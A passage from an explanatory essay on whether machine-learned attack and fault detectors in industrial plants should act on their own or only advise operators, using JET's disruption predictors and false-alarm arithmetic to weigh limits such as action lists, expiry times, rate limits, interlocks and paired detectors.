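Thirty plants could collect 30 years of experience in one year, but only if they are similar enough for one plant's record to apply to the others. The calculation also assumes that the plants are independent, so it would not hold if a single faulty software update made every copy of the detector trip on the same morning.

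Engineers have to retrain a detector to keep it accurate, which creates a further difficulty because each new version is, strictly speaking, a different detector. If they retrain it every year, no version ever has more than one year of evidence at that plant, and the best they can show is fewer than three wrong trips a year. Replaying old data through each new version helps to check for false alarms, but it can't show how the plant would have reacted to the detector's commands.

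I think this conflict is the best argument for the advice-only side.

Engineers can approve a conventional relay without waiting decades because they can read its logic and estimate how often its parts fail. Nobody can read a neural network's logic in the same way, so the owner depends much more on the detector's operating record.

The rate of missed attacks is even harder to bound, because attackers choose what they do. If a detector has caught all of the last 60 attacks, then by the same arithmetic it probably misses fewer than 5%, provided that future attacks are random draws from the same population. The graph network detected 20 of 41 attacks. An intruder who found out which 21 it missed could use one of those every time, and the detection rate would fall from 49% to zero without any change in the detector or the plant.

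### The disruption predictors at JET

Learned detectors at the Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion experiment in the UK, had frequent events to learn from, which industrial plants can't provide. JET was a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine a gas heated to more than 100 million kelvin. The hot gas, called a plasma, sometimes collapses suddenly, which is known as a disruption. *Disruption prediction with artificial intelligence techniques in tokamak plasmas* (Vega, Murari and colleagues, 2022) explains that a disruption releases most of the plasma's energy in about a millisecond and can damage the machine beyond repair. Theory can't predict disruptions reliably, so researchers train predictors on earlier runs of the machine, called discharges.

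The best-known predictor, APODIS, checks seven signals every millisecond. It is a support vector machine, an algorithm that finds the boundary that best separates two classes. *Results of the JET real-time disruption predictor in the ITER-like wall campaigns* covers 991 discharges. APODIS caught 98.36% of the disruptions, on average 426 milliseconds in advance, with a false-alarm rate of 0.92%. Its training data all came from before JET replaced its carbon wall with a metal one, so unlike the water treatment detectors, it worked despite a major change to the machine.

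*Applications of Deep Learning to Nuclear Fusion Research* (2018) reports worse performance for APODIS, with a success rate of 85.38% and a false-alarm rate of 2.46%. The two sets of figures may cover different discharges or treat late alarms differently. At JET, an alarm less than 30 milliseconds before a disruption is too late for mitigation, which takes at least that long.

APODIS had authority, at least for a time. *Adaptive predictors based on probabilistic SVM for real time disruption mitigation* (Murari, Lungaroni and colleagues, 2018) states that JET used it in closed loop to trigger mitigation. There appears to be no public count of how often it did so or how those discharges ended, so the success rates describe only its predictions. *Performance analysis of the centroid method predictor* says that JET's staff also installed a simpler learned predictor "for disruption mitigation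 purposes", but that phrase doesn't establish whether the predictor ever triggered mitigation.

Even so, the numbers show why authority is easier to justify there. About 20% of discharges disrupted in one of JET's operating scenarios and 80% in another. With a predictor that catches 98% of disruptions and has a 2% false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real at the lower figure is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.98}{0.2 \times 0.98 + 0.8 \times 0.02} \approx 92\%.$$

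For the plant with one attack in ten years and 31.5 false alarms a year, 0.3% of alarms were real. JET's operators could also measure the false-alarm rate in a reasonable time, because about 300 undisturbed discharges without a false alarm are enough to show a rate below 1%, and JET ran 991 discharges in three campaigns. A wrong stop at JET also does less harm, because a discharge is a short experiment that would soon have ended anyway. But Vega and colleagues warn that false alarms waste resources and can damage the machine.

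JET's experience also suggests that engineers' rules can go out of date, as learned ones do. An older rule there triggered mitigation when one magnetic signal reached a threshold that staff had set by hand. Murari and colleagues report that staff had to adjust the threshold more than once in each experimental campaign. An engineer's rule may go out of date as quickly as a learned one unless it refers to a fixed physical limit, such as the pressure that a vessel can withstand.

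Giving a predictor authority makes its mistakes harder to count. Murari and colleagues note that once an alarm has ended a discharge, experts can't always tell whether the plasma would have disrupted. Likewise, if a detector in a plant trips a pump in response to a suspected attack, nobody finds out whether the tank would have overflowed. Milder actions leave better evidence. When a detector replaces a sensor reading, the original sensor keeps recording, and engineers can later compare its readings with the replacements.

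At J-TEXT, a Chinese tokamak, a neural network predicts disruptions caused by excessive density, about 40 milliseconds ahead on average, and closes the valve that lets in more gas, according to *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (2026). Closing the valve removes a cause of the disruption without deliberately ending the discharge, and is probably a better model for industry than an emergency stop.

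Later fusion machines may not share JET's advantages either. ITER, a much larger tokamak, must keep disruptions below 5% of its pulses at full current, so it will provide fewer examples to learn from, and each disruption could do far more damage. Vega and colleagues add that traditional predictors quickly get worse when discharges differ from the training data, and that they have been difficult to transfer between machines.

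### Ways to limit the harm of a mistake

Operators who can't prove that their detector rarely makes mistakes can still limit the effects of each mistake, most simply by restricting the detector to a fixed list of actions. Engineers can test five actions in every important state of a process, which is hardly possible for 329 actions in any order. But the effects of each action must also stay fixed. One of EAIRS's five actions stops every program that isn't on a list of approved programs, and the system periodically updates that list while the device seems normal. If the detector has missed an intruder, the update could approve the intruder's program.

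An expiry time limits how long a wrong action lasts. With 31.5 wrong isolations a year, an eight-hour limit allows up to 252 hours of unnecessary isolation, and a 15-minute limit allows about eight. The short limit suits a workstation, but an intruder could wait for it to pass, so a person has to check the alarm before then. Expiry does little to reduce the harm from a wrong trip, because restarting a plant takes much longer than stopping it and has its own dangers.

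Engineers can also limit how often the detector acts. For example, it might be allowed to isolate two devices in any 24 hours and only advise after that. If each action triggers 0.9 further actions on average, one false alarm leads to ten actions on average without the limit and at most two with it. However, an intruder could provoke two harmless isolations and then begin the real attack. Supporters of wide authority would also object that an attack on many devices would use up the allowance just when the detector was most useful. Separate allowances for each part of the plant would reduce both problems. It still seems right to accept some loss of protection, because a person should check whether a detector that would otherwise isolate a tenth device in an hour is responding to a disaster or causing one.

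A verified switch is a fixed interlock, like the one the water tank needed, whose logic engineers have checked completely. It passes a command only if the plant's current state makes the command safe, and otherwise leaves the ordinary controls in charge. A switch with ten on-or-off inputs has 1,024 possible combinations, and a test program can try them all. A neural network that reads 51 sensors and actuators has too many possible inputs to test this way. The switch still depends on accurate inputs, so signals such as a valve's position have to arrive over wiring that an intruder can't reach. It also doesn't check whether an action is needed, so it will let the detector stop a healthy pump whenever stopping it is safe.

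Requiring two detectors to agree is meant to prevent such needless actions, and on paper the benefit is enormous. If each gives a false alarm in one of every 1,000 decisions and their errors are independent, both are wrong together once in a million decisions. But if they share a fraction $s$ of their errors, the probability becomes

$$p_{\text{both}} = s\,p + \bigl((1-s)\,p\bigr)^2.$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $s = 0.1$, this is about one in 10,000, a hundred times worse.

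Koistinen and colleagues built two detectors that could be paired in this way. One reads physical measurements and the other reads network traffic, including part of the message contents. Each flagged about one in 1,000 normal ten-second windows, and a year contains 3,153,600 windows of that length.

| Arrangement | Expected false alarms a year |
|---|---|
| One detector | 3,154 |
| Two that must agree, independent errors | 3 |
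| Two that must agree, a tenth of errors shared | 318 |

The paper doesn't report how many false alarms the two detectors had in common, so the true figure could lie anywhere between the first two rows of the table, or lower if they rarely raise false alarms together. Of the 41 attacks, the physical detector caught 20, the network detector caught 22, and at least one of them caught 26, so only 16 were caught by both. A plant that waited for the detectors to agree would have left the other 25 attacks without a response.

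Detectors are also quite likely to share errors, even when their designs differ. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, four detectors each exceeded their limits during at least 78% of later normal operation, so any two of them must have exceeded their limits together more than half the time. A change in the plant had made them all wrong at once, and checking one against another would have helped very little.

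The second detector should therefore work on a different principle and use different inputs. On the reactor, it could be a separately wired pressure switch with a fixed limit. The learned detector could then trip the feed only when the real pressure was already high, which would prevent most wrong trips during normal operation. The pair would not trip the feed during an attack that caused damage without raising the pressure, so the learned detector would still have to send those alarms to a person.
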